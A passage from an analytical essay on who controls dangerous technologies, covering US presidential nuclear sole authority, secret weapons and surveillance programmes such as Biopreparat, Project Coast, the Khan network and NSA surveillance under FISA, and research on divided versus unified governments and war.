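The present case for giving the US president sole authority to order a nuclear strike is based on speed. A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that. After the military has detected and assessed an attack, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide, according to the Congressional Research Service. The president doesn't need anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, expects legal doubts to lead to a discussion and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

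CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* questions whether this is civilian control at all, since a president may defer to military expertise. The doubt is reasonable because the president would have only minutes to choose from a book of options written by military planners, much as Kennedy had to choose among air strikes the Air Force had designed.

The argument from speed applies only in some crises. Feaver distinguishes between a crisis in which the military wakes the president because missiles may be on their way and one in which the president wakes the military because he or she wants to strike first. In the second kind, there will often be time to ask someone else, and most proposals for reform apply to it. A bill introduced in 2025 would forbid a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Another would require the defence secretary to notify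 Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if war had not been declared. None of the current bills has become law, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them when the new Congress meets in January 2027. A 2023 poll that Knight-Boyle cites found that 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

Opponents reply that a president may need to strike first, for instance to destroy missiles an enemy is about to launch, and that a public debate would reveal the plan. Allies who rely on American protection might trust it less if Congress had to vote. The law is also unsettled on how far Congress can limit the president's powers as commander in chief.

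A smaller reform would require one or two other officials to agree to a first strike, and the choice of officials matters a great deal. In 2018 Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the defence secretary confirm that the order is genuine and the attorney general confirm that it is legal. This would be quick, could stay secret and might stop an impulsive president. It would do less against one who had already filled both posts with loyal friends, as Yoon did with his defence ministry. Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter preferred to ask people in the line of succession, such as the vice president and the speaker of the House, whom the president cannot dismiss. From January the speaker will be a Democrat, so under their rule a Republican president would need the opposition's consent to start a nuclear war. Supporters would call that the purpose of the rule, but opponents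 would object that it gives a rival party a say in military command.

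## Weapons and surveillance programmes hidden from the rest of government

Requiring a second official's consent can stop a nuclear strike only if that official hears of the order. People at least know that nuclear weapons exist, but officials have kept other dangerous programmes secret from legislators, judges, ministers and sometimes the head of government. These people had the legal power to stop the programmes but could not use it because they did not know the programmes existed.

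### How officials hide a programme

Secret programmes usually have compartments, which are lists of the people who may know about them. High rank alone doesn't put anyone on the list. Compartments are an ordinary precaution against spies, but whoever controls the list also decides which colleagues know enough to object.

A secret is also less likely to leak when fewer people know it. At Vector, a Soviet virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of the 4,200 staff were cleared to know the full purpose of the work. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance of a leak that year would be 98.5 percent if all 4,200 knew, but 3 percent if only 30 did.

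Legislators might still notice the cost, so officials put the money under misleading headings. In 1943 a Senate committee on war spending, led by Harry Truman, began asking about a huge plant in Washington state. The secretary of war asked Truman to drop the matter, and he did. The plant was built to make plutonium for the atomic bomb. Truman did not get a full briefing on the bomb until 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

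Private companies are useful to hidden programmes because their payrolls and purchases do not appear in government accounts. They may also hold the information an agency wants. From 1945 to 1975, three American telegraph companies gave the army, and later the National Security Agency (NSA), copies of millions of international telegrams without a court order.

Even overseers on the list depend on the people who run a secret programme for nearly everything they learn about it.

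If one of the three independent veto holders in the earlier example runs a programme that the other two don't know about, they cannot veto its misuse, and the risk rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975. The treaty forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. When the Soviet government signed, it had already decided to expand its germ weapons programme.

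*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traced that decision largely to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist, wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West, and believed the Party's leaders would pay for a weapon sooner than for medicines. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing germ-weapons programme, wanted to keep it going. The Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, left most decisions about weapons to the military. President Nixon had ended the American germ-weapons programme in 1969, but the security police told Soviet scientists that it was continuing, and very few people had the clearance to check.

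Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian research organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. The programme stayed secret until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain.

*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes translated internal papers that record what happened next in Moscow. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested telling the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation. Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov, who joined the coup against Gorbachev the following year, objected that sharing information would contradict everything the country had said. The foreign ministry backed down within a day. Two Party staff members complained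 that the deputy foreign minister had "no right to disclose" such things, even in a draft that went to only 15 people.

The American and British ambassadors protested in May 1990. Gorbachev asked for an explanation, and the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry sent him a memo with a selective account of the biological weapons programme. Hoffman concluded that Soviet officials were lying to one another as well as to the world. But Gorbachev was partly responsible for the deception. In 1986 the Politburo had discussed destroying the weapons, and after the memo he knew enough to stop the denials. In August 1990 his foreign minister still told the Americans that the country had no biological weapons.

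President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, two decades after the treaty, and ordered it to end. The generals who had run it mostly kept their influence, and the military laboratories never opened to foreign inspectors. The U.S. State Department (2025) judged that Russia had absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and noted that Russian law now makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. Russia denies having an offensive programme. The accusation comes from a rival government, and outsiders cannot test it while the laboratories stay closed.

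### Project Coast

South Africa's apartheid government began a much smaller chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, in 1981. Its official purposes included crowd control and protective equipment for troops, but it also supplied poisons for murdering the government's opponents. Gould and Folb (2002), who give the fullest account in *Project Coast*, pointed out that such a project would have been hard to start before 1973. Until then, a civilian Defence Secretary had to approve everything the armed forces bought, but the government abolished the post that year.

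Front companies did the research, and an army doctor, Wouter Basson, ran the project. A committee of senior officers supervised him, but it usually met about once a year to approve the budget. Basson was the committee's secretary, so he kept its records and decided what its members heard. He could take orders from the special forces or the police without telling his nominal superior, the surgeon-general. Gould and Folb called this an inverted command system, because the committee and the auditor relied on Basson to understand the project.

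Vice-Admiral Murray, who took charge of the defence force's finances in November 1990, found that his department was paying for contracts it had never seen. When he asked for copies in 1992, he was told that they were in a safe somewhere, or that the only person who could open it was abroad. When he pressed the surgeon-general, Daniel Knobel, for an answer, Basson wrote the reply.

Jan Lourens, who had worked for one of the companies, did no better when he tried to report that it had made assassination devices. Knobel said in 1993 that this was not his project. Lourens then tried the defence minister, who would not see him and sent him back to Knobel. Knobel sent him to General Kat Liebenberg, the head of the armed forces, who told him "those toys are mine" and asked for the devices back.

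Some of this ignorance was probably convenient. Knobel insisted he had known little, but a former head of military intelligence did not believe a project's manager could have missed so much.

The project officially closed in 1995, though Gould (2005) put its end in 1993. Most of what the public knows came out by accident. In January 1997 the police arrested Basson on suspicion of dealing in Ecstasy, and trunks of project documents turned up at an associate's home. Apartheid had ended by then, and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission held public hearings on the project in 1998. A judge acquitted Basson of every charge in 2002.

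Rappert, Tandwa and Gould write in *Verification and Transparency* that nobody knows how many people the project harmed. They also question the common belief that South Africa won other countries' trust by telling the truth about it. They think foreign governments came to believe in the country's commitment to the germ-weapons treaty mostly for other reasons.

### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan ran Pakistan's main uranium enrichment laboratory from 1976 to 2001. Because other countries would not sell Pakistan the equipment, he bought it through middlemen in Europe and Dubai. From about 1987 he used many of the same people to sell the technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya.

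Western intelligence agencies watched the network for years before they acted against it. In October 2003 they had a ship carrying parts to Libya diverted to an Italian port. Libya gave up its programme that December and handed over records that identified its suppliers. In February 2004 Khan confessed on television and said he had acted without the government's permission. President Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

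Khan took back the confession in 2008, saying that he had been a scapegoat and that the army had supervised a shipment to North Korea. In 2011 the press published a letter that Khan had released, supposedly written by a North Korean official, which described payments of more than $3 million to two Pakistani generals. Both generals called it a forgery. An American official remembered Pakistan's army chief warning in 1990 that the country might share nuclear technology with Iran if Washington cut off aid. The army chief denied it.

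Khan had unusual freedom. His laboratory bought what it liked with little auditing, and Musharraf wrote in his memoirs that Khan was even responsible for its security. The secrecy Pakistan had created to import equipment also helped Khan export it. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, in *Nuclear Black Markets* (2007), judged that he mostly acted on his own initiative, with some help from officials.

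Official involvement in Khan's sales is most plausible with North Korea, because Pakistan was buying missiles from it, and least plausible with Libya, whose money went largely to Khan and his partners. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question Khan, who died in 2021, so the dispute over the state's role may never end. The army placed the laboratories under a new central organisation in 2000, and Pakistan passed a stricter export law in 2004. Both changes strengthened control over the scientists but gave civilians little more power to check the army.

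### American surveillance from COINTELPRO to 2004

Democracies have hidden programmes too. Between 1956 and 1971 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) ran COINTELPRO, a set of covert operations against groups it considered subversive, including the Communist Party, the Ku Klux Klan, and civil rights and antiwar organisations. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired. In 1964 they sent Martin Luther King Jr. a letter that he took as suggesting he kill himself.

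FBI director J. Edgar Hoover told some attorneys general and White House officials a little about these operations, but gave none of them a full account. In March 1971 a group of antiwar activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent its files to newspapers. One page included the word COINTELPRO without explanation. Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued to find out what it meant, and a court made the government release the first documents in December 1973. The Church Committee later counted 2,370 COINTELPRO actions. It also found that the CIA had opened more than 200,000 letters, and that presidents of both parties had used the FBI to gather political information.

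Congress responded by creating permanent intelligence committees and passing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978. Under the act, before spying on people inside the United States for intelligence purposes, the government had to get approval from a special court that sits in secret.

In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised an NSA programme that bypassed the surveillance court. John Yoo, who wrote the opinions declaring it legal, was the only lawyer who knew about it in the Justice Department office that rules on such questions. The vice president's lawyer would not let the NSA's lawyers read Yoo's opinions. The presiding judge was the only judge on the court who learned of the programme.

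The arrangement broke down when Yoo left and his successors joined the list. Jack Goldsmith concluded that part of the programme had no adequate legal basis. In March 2004, while Attorney General John Ashcroft was seriously ill, his deputy, James Comey, refused to approve the programme's renewal. Two White House officials went to Ashcroft's hospital bed to get his signature, but he also refused. Bush renewed the programme without the signature. A day later, he agreed to change it after learning that Comey, FBI Director Robert Mueller and others were ready to resign.

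The threat worked, as it did in 2021, because the officials would have left together. But they could object only because someone had told them about the programme, and they still kept the dispute secret. The surveillance court approved a version of the suspended collection that July under a different law. The public first learned of the warrantless programme in December 2005 from the *New York Times*, which had held the story for more than a year at the government's request.

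### How the secrets came out

These programmes came to light through a defector, a drug arrest, a foreign intelligence operation, a burglary and a newspaper, not through a legislature's routine work. Courts, committees and new governments mattered a great deal afterwards because they could compel people to produce documents and testify, but they needed to know what to ask for.

These cases are a biased sample because they include only programmes that became public. Overseers may have quietly stopped others, and some may still be secret, so we can't tell from these cases how often secret programmes go wrong. They do show that insiders who object, as Murray and Comey did, can change a programme without anyone outside it being told.

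### The defence of secrecy

Adversaries read disclosures too. A state that learns how another is reading its messages will change its codes, and a public description of a weapon may help someone copy it. Legislators may also leak for political advantage. A comment on the online essay *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* gave two examples of secrecy's benefits. Nuclear scientists who held back their findings helped the American bomb project stay ahead of its rivals, and al-Qaeda began to explore germ weapons after learning that Americans were worried about them.

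The essay responded to *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989). Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, took his title from Niels Bohr, who thought openness was a democracy's best weapon. Kantrowitz accepted that openness helps adversaries, but argued that in a long peacetime rivalry an open society gains more from it than its adversaries do. He made exceptions for wartime and for secrets such as the position of submarines.

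Kantrowitz argued mainly that secrecy protects mistakes. Anyone can correct an ordinary error, but powerful people defend what he called "cherished errors", which their money or reputation depends on. In open science a critic can publish and win the argument on the evidence, whereas in a secret project the dispute becomes a contest of influence within the hierarchy. Secrecy also lets officials hide waste and crimes, and others copy them when they see it is safe. Kantrowitz thought this decay took time, which would explain why the hastily assembled secret projects of the Second World War did so well.

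Kantrowitz proposed that governments fund open research alongside their secret programmes, on the same scientific questions but with no access to the secrets. His example was cryptography. A former NSA director had objected to a few mathematicians publishing their work, because it might alert other countries to weaknesses in their own codes. Kantrowitz replied that the NSA evidently expected this small open group to find things that large secret agencies abroad had missed, and that the group might also find things the NSA had missed. Later events support him. In 2001 the United States adopted an encryption standard chosen through an open competition, in which experts from around the world tried to break the candidates. The NSA later allowed its use for top secret information.

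There is less evidence that secrecy makes organisations steadily worse. Kantrowitz gave few examples, and private companies develop products in secret without falling apart. The same commenter noted that the NSA and many defence contractors have worked in secret for decades with no obvious decline. Project Coast fits Kantrowitz's account of corruption well, and the false reports about American germ weapons look like a cherished error. But neither case shows that openness would have made the country militarily stronger.

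Oversight does not require that much openness. The best arguments for secrecy concern how a weapon works or whom an agency is watching. They are much weaker reasons to hide a programme's existence, cost or legal basis from the legislators and judges who oversee it. Yoo's opinions contained legal reasoning, and the NSA's lawyers already knew what the agency was collecting. Kantrowitz expected artificial intelligence to have military uses as important as nuclear weapons and to need much more openness. Secret AI may be especially hard to oversee, since even the officials who run it may not understand how it reaches its results.

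### How well the reforms after 1975 worked

The surveillance court approved about 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012 and rejected 11. These figures, which critics often cite as proof that the court is a rubber stamp, don't show how many applications the government changed or withdrew after judges raised objections. In a three-month count in 2013, about a quarter of applications changed substantially.

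The more serious weakness is that the court usually hears only the government's side and cannot investigate for itself. In 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been checking new telephone records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the standard the court had set. The judges had believed for more than two years that every number on the list met it.

In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the FBI's applications to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and found 17 significant errors or omissions. He then looked at 29 other applications and found mistakes or missing paperwork in every one. The department replied that only two of the errors were material and neither made the surveillance invalid. The inspector general had access to the FBI's files, which let him find errors that the judges could not.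 The reviews suggest carelessness was widespread, though serious distortion may have been less common.

The court also approved some programmes that the public would not have expected the law to allow. From 2006 it let the NSA collect records of most Americans' telephone calls. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed this in 2013. An appeals court ruled the collection illegal in 2015, and Congress passed a law ending it a few weeks later. That law also requires the government to publish the surveillance court's most important opinions, with redactions if necessary, and allows outside lawyers to argue before the court.

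Most of the current dispute is about Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008. It lets the government collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The FISA court approves the general rules once a year. The collection includes Americans' messages with those foreigners, and agencies can later search for the Americans by name. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that the FBI had made more than 278,000 improper searches. Congress made 56 changes in 2024, but supporters and critics still disagree about how to interpret the numbers since then, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026).

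By the official count, agencies made 7,724 searches for Americans in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2024, while the number of foreign targets rose by about a fifth, to nearly 350,000. A critic quoted in Newsmax's *Trump Urges Extending Foreign Surveillance Program Despite Privacy Concerns* (2026) called the count incomplete. If press reports are accurate, an unpublished ruling by the surveillance court supports that criticism. The judges reportedly objected that agencies had used filters to pull up Americans' messages without recording this as a search, so neither the audits nor the annual count included these searches. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion piece, contrasted this with the FBI director's statement that more than 99 percent of the bureau's searches followed the rules.

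The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an agency that reviews surveillance programmes, has also become a weaker check. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left it with too few members to take official action.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, after the House of Representatives rejected an extension. The surveillance continued because existing court orders remain valid until they run out. The court had approved another year of it in March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told Michigan Public that the lapse was not a "horrific risk", but that Congress was irresponsible to accept any risk it could have avoided.

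If Congress does nothing before the orders expire in March 2027, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. Two Republican committee chairs have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. If such an order covered collection inside the United States, it would repeat Bush's 2001 decision to bypass the court.

Because the law expires, the government has to ask legislators to renew the power, which gives them a check even if they haven't discovered an abuse. *FISA* (Grayer, 2026) reported in April that some Democrats who used to support Section 702 had become reluctant to renew it for an administration they distrust. But two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, are trying to renew it before the new Congress meets in January, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy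 Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably demand changes to the law.

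## Divided and unified governments compared

Some ways of dividing power within a government make it safer with a dangerous technology, but others may be worse than having a single ruler. Project Coast and Biopreparat went wrong partly because small groups ran them with almost no oversight, which seems to be a reason to divide power. The Japanese officers who seized Manchuria in 1931 also escaped supervision, but they could do so because power in Tokyo was divided.

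### The case for a single decision-maker

Alexander Hamilton defended a single president in *The Federalist 70* (1788) against people who wanted an executive council. He thought one person would act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" than several. He gave as much weight to accountability, arguing that when several people share an office, each can blame the others for a disaster, and the public cannot tell whom to punish.

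Foreign governments also benefit from dealing with one authority, because a leader's promise is unreliable if the leader does not control the people who must keep it. In February 1999, Pakistani troops were already moving into the mountains above Kargil when the prime ministers of India and Pakistan signed a declaration in Lahore promising to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

A ruler in full control removes the danger that a unit with its own access to the technology will act alone. Such a ruler also doesn't need to make concessions to win allies. In December 2022 the far-right Jewish Power party, with six of the 120 seats in Israel's parliament, obtained the ministry in charge of the police in return for joining Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition. A prime minister whose own party held a majority could have refused.

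The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that a ruler who expects to stay in power has a selfish reason not to ruin the country, because the ruler gains when all of it prospers. A faction that controls one ministry for a few years has less reason to care what happens to the rest of the country.

All this depends on the ruler's judgement, which Hamilton did not rely on. He wanted one person to run the executive, constrained by a legislature that controlled the money, courts that could rule against the executive, and regular elections. President Trump has said that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs, which keeps Hamilton's single executive but leaves out these checks.

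### The case for several

A plan that needs wide consent has to appeal to people who don't share its authors' aims. Most useful projects can win that consent, if slowly, but a plan to spy on the opposition usually can't. If a faction tries to take over, one by one, the bodies whose consent it needs, its early attempts also warn the rest.

Divided governments are also better at discovering their own mistakes. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials feared punishment and reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain based on those reports. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a private letter to Mao Zedong. Mao circulated the letter, denounced Peng and removed him, and officials then pushed the policy harder. By most estimates, the famine killed tens of millions of people. In *Development as Freedom*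 (1999) the economist Amartya Sen argued that no major famine had ever struck an independent democracy with a fairly free press, because a government that faces newspapers and elections has to respond. Critics have offered exceptions, such as Malawi in 2002, but none on the scale of China's famine.

The argument fails where the people who could object have never heard of the plan or all owe their posts to the leader.

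### A veto for every faction

The online essay *The Worst Form Of Government (Except For Everything Else We’ve Tried)* takes the pluralist case further. It proposes giving each major faction in a country a de facto veto and holding ordinary majority votes only within each faction. Otherwise, a group with 51 percent of the votes can do what it likes to the other 49 percent, who may decide to fight.

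The essay gives two examples. In the early United States, every state had two senators whatever its population, so the South could block laws it disliked. By late 1860 Kansas was about to join the Union on the northern side and end that veto, and South Carolina seceded in December. In Iraq after the American invasion, Shia parties won close to half the seats in the 2005 elections and came to dominate the government. A Sunni revolt grew into civil war in 2013 and 2014. The essay suggests that vetoes for Shia, Sunnis and perhaps Kurds would probably have prevented the war.

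Neither example fits very well. The free states had outnumbered the slave states in the Senate since California joined in 1850, and by 1860 the count was 18 to 15. As one reader commented, Abraham Lincoln's election that November did more to start the war than Kansas did. A veto also protects whoever holds it, sometimes at the expense of people who have none. The southern veto protected slavery, and the nearly four million enslaved people belonged to no faction that had a vote.

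Iraq tried something close to the proposal. Until 2010 it had a presidency council of a Kurd, a Sunni and a Shia. Any of them could send a law back to parliament, which needed three fifths of its members to overrule them. The worst sectarian fighting of the decade still broke out in 2006. The council had some power over laws, but Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki gradually brought army and police units under his own office.

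Other readers of the essay pointed out that Britain has done well without a minority veto, that Lebanon has had one for decades, and that the Northern Ireland Assembly works partly this way. The last two show both the benefits and the drawbacks of such a system. Under the 1998 peace agreement, unionists and nationalists must govern Northern Ireland together, and either side can bring down the executive by walking out. Walkouts left the region without an executive for about five of the seven years up to February 2024, but the conflict that killed some 3,500 people has not resumed.

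Lebanon reserves its presidency for a Maronite Christian, the post of prime minister for a Sunni Muslim and that of speaker for a Shia. It has not held a census since 1932, because new figures might undermine this division of posts. The arrangement did not prevent a civil war from 1975 to 1990, and it left the presidency empty from October 2022 to January 2025. One faction, Hezbollah, also kept its own army, and in October 2023 it began firing rockets into Israel without the government's consent. The factions could block almost any decision of the state, but they could not stop one of their number from attacking another country.

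One commenter gave a better explanation of why some divided countries stay calm. If religion, class, region and occupation split people along different lines, nobody can assemble a lasting majority against a fixed minority, so no group needs a permanent veto. Madison made the same argument about large republics. Such divisions are harder to create than a veto, because governments have little control over how a society divides.

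### When nobody can govern

Richard Pildes, the law professor who argued that political punishment keeps presidents within the law, worries about governments having too little power. In *Political Fragmentation in Democracies of the West*, Pildes (2021) defined fragmentation as the spread of political power into so many hands that a government can no longer gather enough authority to function. He called it perhaps the most lasting challenge facing Western democracies.

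Pildes's evidence is mostly about delay. After Germany's 2017 election, the parties took six months to form a government, the longest wait since the Second World War. Sweden took 134 days to form one in 2018 and 2019, and Spain held four national elections between 2015 and 2019. The US Congress passed about 10.6 significant laws per term in its ten most polarised terms and about 16 in its ten least polarised. Since Pildes wrote, France's National Assembly has brought down two prime ministers within a year, in December 2024 and September 2025.

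Delay is a mild harm compared with nuclear war. Belgium went 541 days without a full government in 2010 and 2011, and public services kept running. Pildes was more concerned that people who see a legislature fail for years may want a leader who promises to push it aside. This happened in Germany between the wars. After its last majority coalition collapsed in March 1930, the Reichstag was too split to support another, and chancellors governed by presidential decree for almost three years before Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor.

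Fragmentation endangers the vetoes themselves, because voters tired of waiting for a budget may give up the vetoes on surveillance and weapons as well.

### Logrolling and overexpansion

The American political scientist Jack Snyder thought the most dangerous governments were those in between, where a handful of powerful groups share control. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), he compared Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States to explain why great powers sometimes expand until they have provoked more enemies than they can fight.

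Snyder started from the fact that expansion greatly benefits some people while everyone shares the burden. A navy gains ships and promotions from a naval race, and steel firms gain orders, but taxpayers and conscripts bear most of the burden. No single group is strong enough to impose its project on the rest, so the groups trade support, which Americans call logrolling. For example, the navy backs the army's war plan in return for the army's support for the naval budget.

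These groups justify the result by spreading what Snyder called myths of empire. They claim that the enemy is weak and will back down if threatened, that attacking is easier than defending, or that losing one distant outpost will lead to the loss of all the others. They also employ many of the experts on such questions, so few people can contradict them. Eventually some leaders believe these myths themselves.

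A made-up example shows how a bargain among a few groups can go wrong. Suppose an army, a navy and an industrial lobby each want one project. Each project brings its sponsor a benefit of 10, but causes a loss of 3 to each of the three groups, including its sponsor, and a loss of 10 to the rest of the country. A group that got only its own project would gain 7. If all three projects go ahead, each group gains only 10 − 9, or 1. That is still better than nothing, so the bargain holds, and the rest of the country loses 30. Now suppose the three projects together drive the country's enemies into an alliance, which raises each group's losses from 9 to 12. Each group then has a net loss of 2 as well.

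A single ruler who bore all the costs would reject each project, because it brings in 10 and costs 19. Voters would also reject it if they understood the figures, because most of them belong to the rest of the country. This is why Snyder expected more restraint from unitary governments and from broad democracies. He made an exception for a single ruler who believes the myths himself, as Hitler did, because nobody is left to stop him.

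Germany before 1914 is Snyder's clearest European case. Landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which angered Russia. Heavy industry and the navy wanted a battle fleet, which angered Britain. The army's war plan required a rapid attack on France through Belgium. Each policy had a powerful sponsor, and together the policies left Germany facing Russia, Britain and France at once.

Snyder traced such systems, which he called cartelised, to the timing of industrialisation. Countries that industrialised early, such as Britain, developed many scattered interests, and those that did so very late, such as the Soviet Union, came under one central authority. Germany and Japan fell between the two, and power there was concentrated in heavy industry and the armed forces. Kelly (2012), in *China & Snyder’s “Myths of Empire” (1)*, suggested that a system with so few meaningful groups is better called oligarchy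 than pluralism. The distinction is useful here because such a government would score well on a count of vetoes, even though the vetoes fail because their holders trade them with one another.

Snyder's five cases cannot prove a theory this broad, and overexpansion is easy to identify once a country has lost. In *Realism and Domestic Politics* (1992), Fareed Zakaria also objected that Snyder assumed the international system rewards moderation, then used domestic politics to explain why some states were not moderate. Britain was a democracy, yet it ruled almost a quarter of the world's people by 1914. Snyder could answer that he set out to explain expansion that ruins a country, and that Britain usually pulled back when the costs rose.

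### Imperial Japan

Japan's 1889 constitution made the emperor commander of the armed forces. The chiefs of the army and navy staffs reported to him directly, so the cabinet could not give them operational orders. For long periods the rules also required the army and navy ministers to be serving officers. The army could therefore bring down a government by withdrawing its minister and refusing to name another, and the cabinet had no dependable way to block the army's actions.

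On the night of 18 September 1931, officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force that guarded a railway in Manchuria, set off an explosion on the line near Mukden. The explosion did so little damage that a train passed over the spot soon afterwards. The officers blamed Chinese soldiers, attacked the local garrison and held the city by morning. Two staff officers, Itagaki Seishiro and Ishiwara Kanji, had planned the operation. Officials in Tokyo had heard rumours of the plot and sent a general with a message to restrain them, but he sympathised with the plotters and did not deliver it in time.

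The cabinet decided the next day not to widen the conflict. On 21 September the commander of Japanese forces in Korea sent troops across the border without the emperor's order, and the following day the cabinet agreed to pay for them. The government fell in December. By March 1932 the army had set up a puppet state, Manchukuo, and in May a group of naval officers shot the new prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi. After a wave of public sympathy for his killers, the courts gave them prison terms.

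The seizure of Manchuria was a case of separate access. Logrolling became more important later. The army saw the Soviet Union as the main enemy and wanted to expand on the Asian mainland. The navy wanted to move south towards the oil of the Dutch East Indies, and it justified its budget by the need to match the United States. In August 1936 the government adopted both aims. It did so again on 2 July 1941, four years into a war with China that it could not finish. An imperial conference that day agreed to prepare for war against the Soviet Union and to advance further into French Indochina. The United States, which supplied about four fifths of Japan's oil, responded by cutting off the supply.

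Several admirals doubted that Japan could win a long war against America. But the navy had received money for decades to prepare for that war, and admitting that it could not win would have given the army an argument for taking that money. When the cabinet's leaders met in October 1941, the navy minister left the decision to the prime minister, and Japan attacked two months later.

The army did not lack information either. *Planning for War* describes staff officers who had learned to study the economies and logistics of possible enemies, and asks why they went to war with larger and richer countries between 1931 and 1945 despite what their own research showed. Snyder's theory partly explains this. A report that Japan would lose threatened every service's share of the bargain, and no one above the services had both the power and the will to act on it.

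*Japanese Policy and Strategy, 1931-July 1941*, from the US Army's history of the war, gives a simpler account, in which extremists gained power after a decade of liberal government and set out to take territory. That would make Japan a case of capture by one faction, but nobody controlled the whole government. Even Tojo Hideki, who was both prime minister and army minister from October 1941, had no authority over the navy. Louise Young's *Japan's Total Empire* (1998) complicates both accounts by showing how eagerly newspapers, political parties and much of the public supported the conquest of Manchuria. A broader democracy might not have restrained the army in 1931, at least until people saw how much the conquest cost.

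### Dictators and the start of wars

Statistics across countries can show whether Japan's pattern is common. Scholars used to compare democracies with all other governments as a single group. Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, divided dictatorships by whether other powerful people could remove the leader and whether civilians or military officers ruled.

| | Other elites can remove the leader | Nobody can be relied on to do so |
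|---|---|---|
| Civilians | Machine, such as the Soviet Union under Khrushchev | Boss, such as Saddam Hussein |
| Officers | Junta, such as Argentina in the early 1980s | Strongman, such as Idi Amin |

Jessica Weeks reasoned that a leader who can lose office over a failed military venture will avoid starting one. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and their complaints included his decision to place missiles in Cuba. Weeks also expected military officers to see force as more useful than civilians do. To test these ideas, she recorded whether one country in a pair began a militarised dispute with the other, by threatening, displaying or using force, in each year from 1946 to 1999.

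Machines started disputes no more often than democracies did, but juntas, bosses and strongmen all started them significantly more often. In her later book, *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Weeks found that bosses and strongmen were also more likely to lose the wars they fought, but more likely to stay in power afterwards. Saddam Hussein, for example, lost in Kuwait in 1991 and ruled for another twelve years.

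The finding about officers has not held up well. Nam Kyu Kim argued in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* (2016) that neighbours with claims on a country's land could cause both military rule and conflict, because a threatened country builds a large army and a large army can take power. When Kim controlled for territorial rivalries, military regimes no longer started more disputes than civilian dictatorships. Without that control, they were more aggressive only in disputes about territory.

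This test may be flawed, because if military rulers create some of the rivalries themselves, controlling for rivalries hides part of the harm they do. Kim's evidence that military rule tends to emerge where such threats already exist makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The finding about constraints held up better. In Kim's results, civilian dictatorships with one dominant leader were consistently the most belligerent of all, and monarchies the most peaceful.

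Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*, reviewed Weeks's book and raised other problems. The Gulf monarchies fit none of the four types, and since many machines were communist states, their ideology might explain their caution. Alexander Downes's objection matters more for factions. Weeks treated interwar Japan as a junta, but Downes thought her scheme lacked a type, a civilian government that has to fear its own army. Such an army can threaten to remove leaders who hold back, or commit the state to a fight without their approval, so answering to other people makes a leader safer only if those people prefer peace.

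In early 2016, Dan Reiter concluded from the same book that China was unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea, because Weeks generally classed it as a machine after 1976. Two years later China abolished the limit on presidential terms, and Xi Jinping has since removed most of the generals who sat with him on the Central Military Commission. By Weeks's criteria, China has moved towards a boss regime, so her theory now predicts a greater risk of such disputes.

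More recent work supports the idea that concentrated power is harmful at home too. In *Personalization of Power and Repression in Dictatorships* (2020), Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Joseph Wright and Xu Xu measured how much power each dictator personally held over time, and found that repression increased as he gained more. Because they followed changes within a regime, fixed differences between countries are less likely to explain the result. However, a ruler who feels threatened might both take more power and increase repression.

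### Which governments seek nuclear weapons

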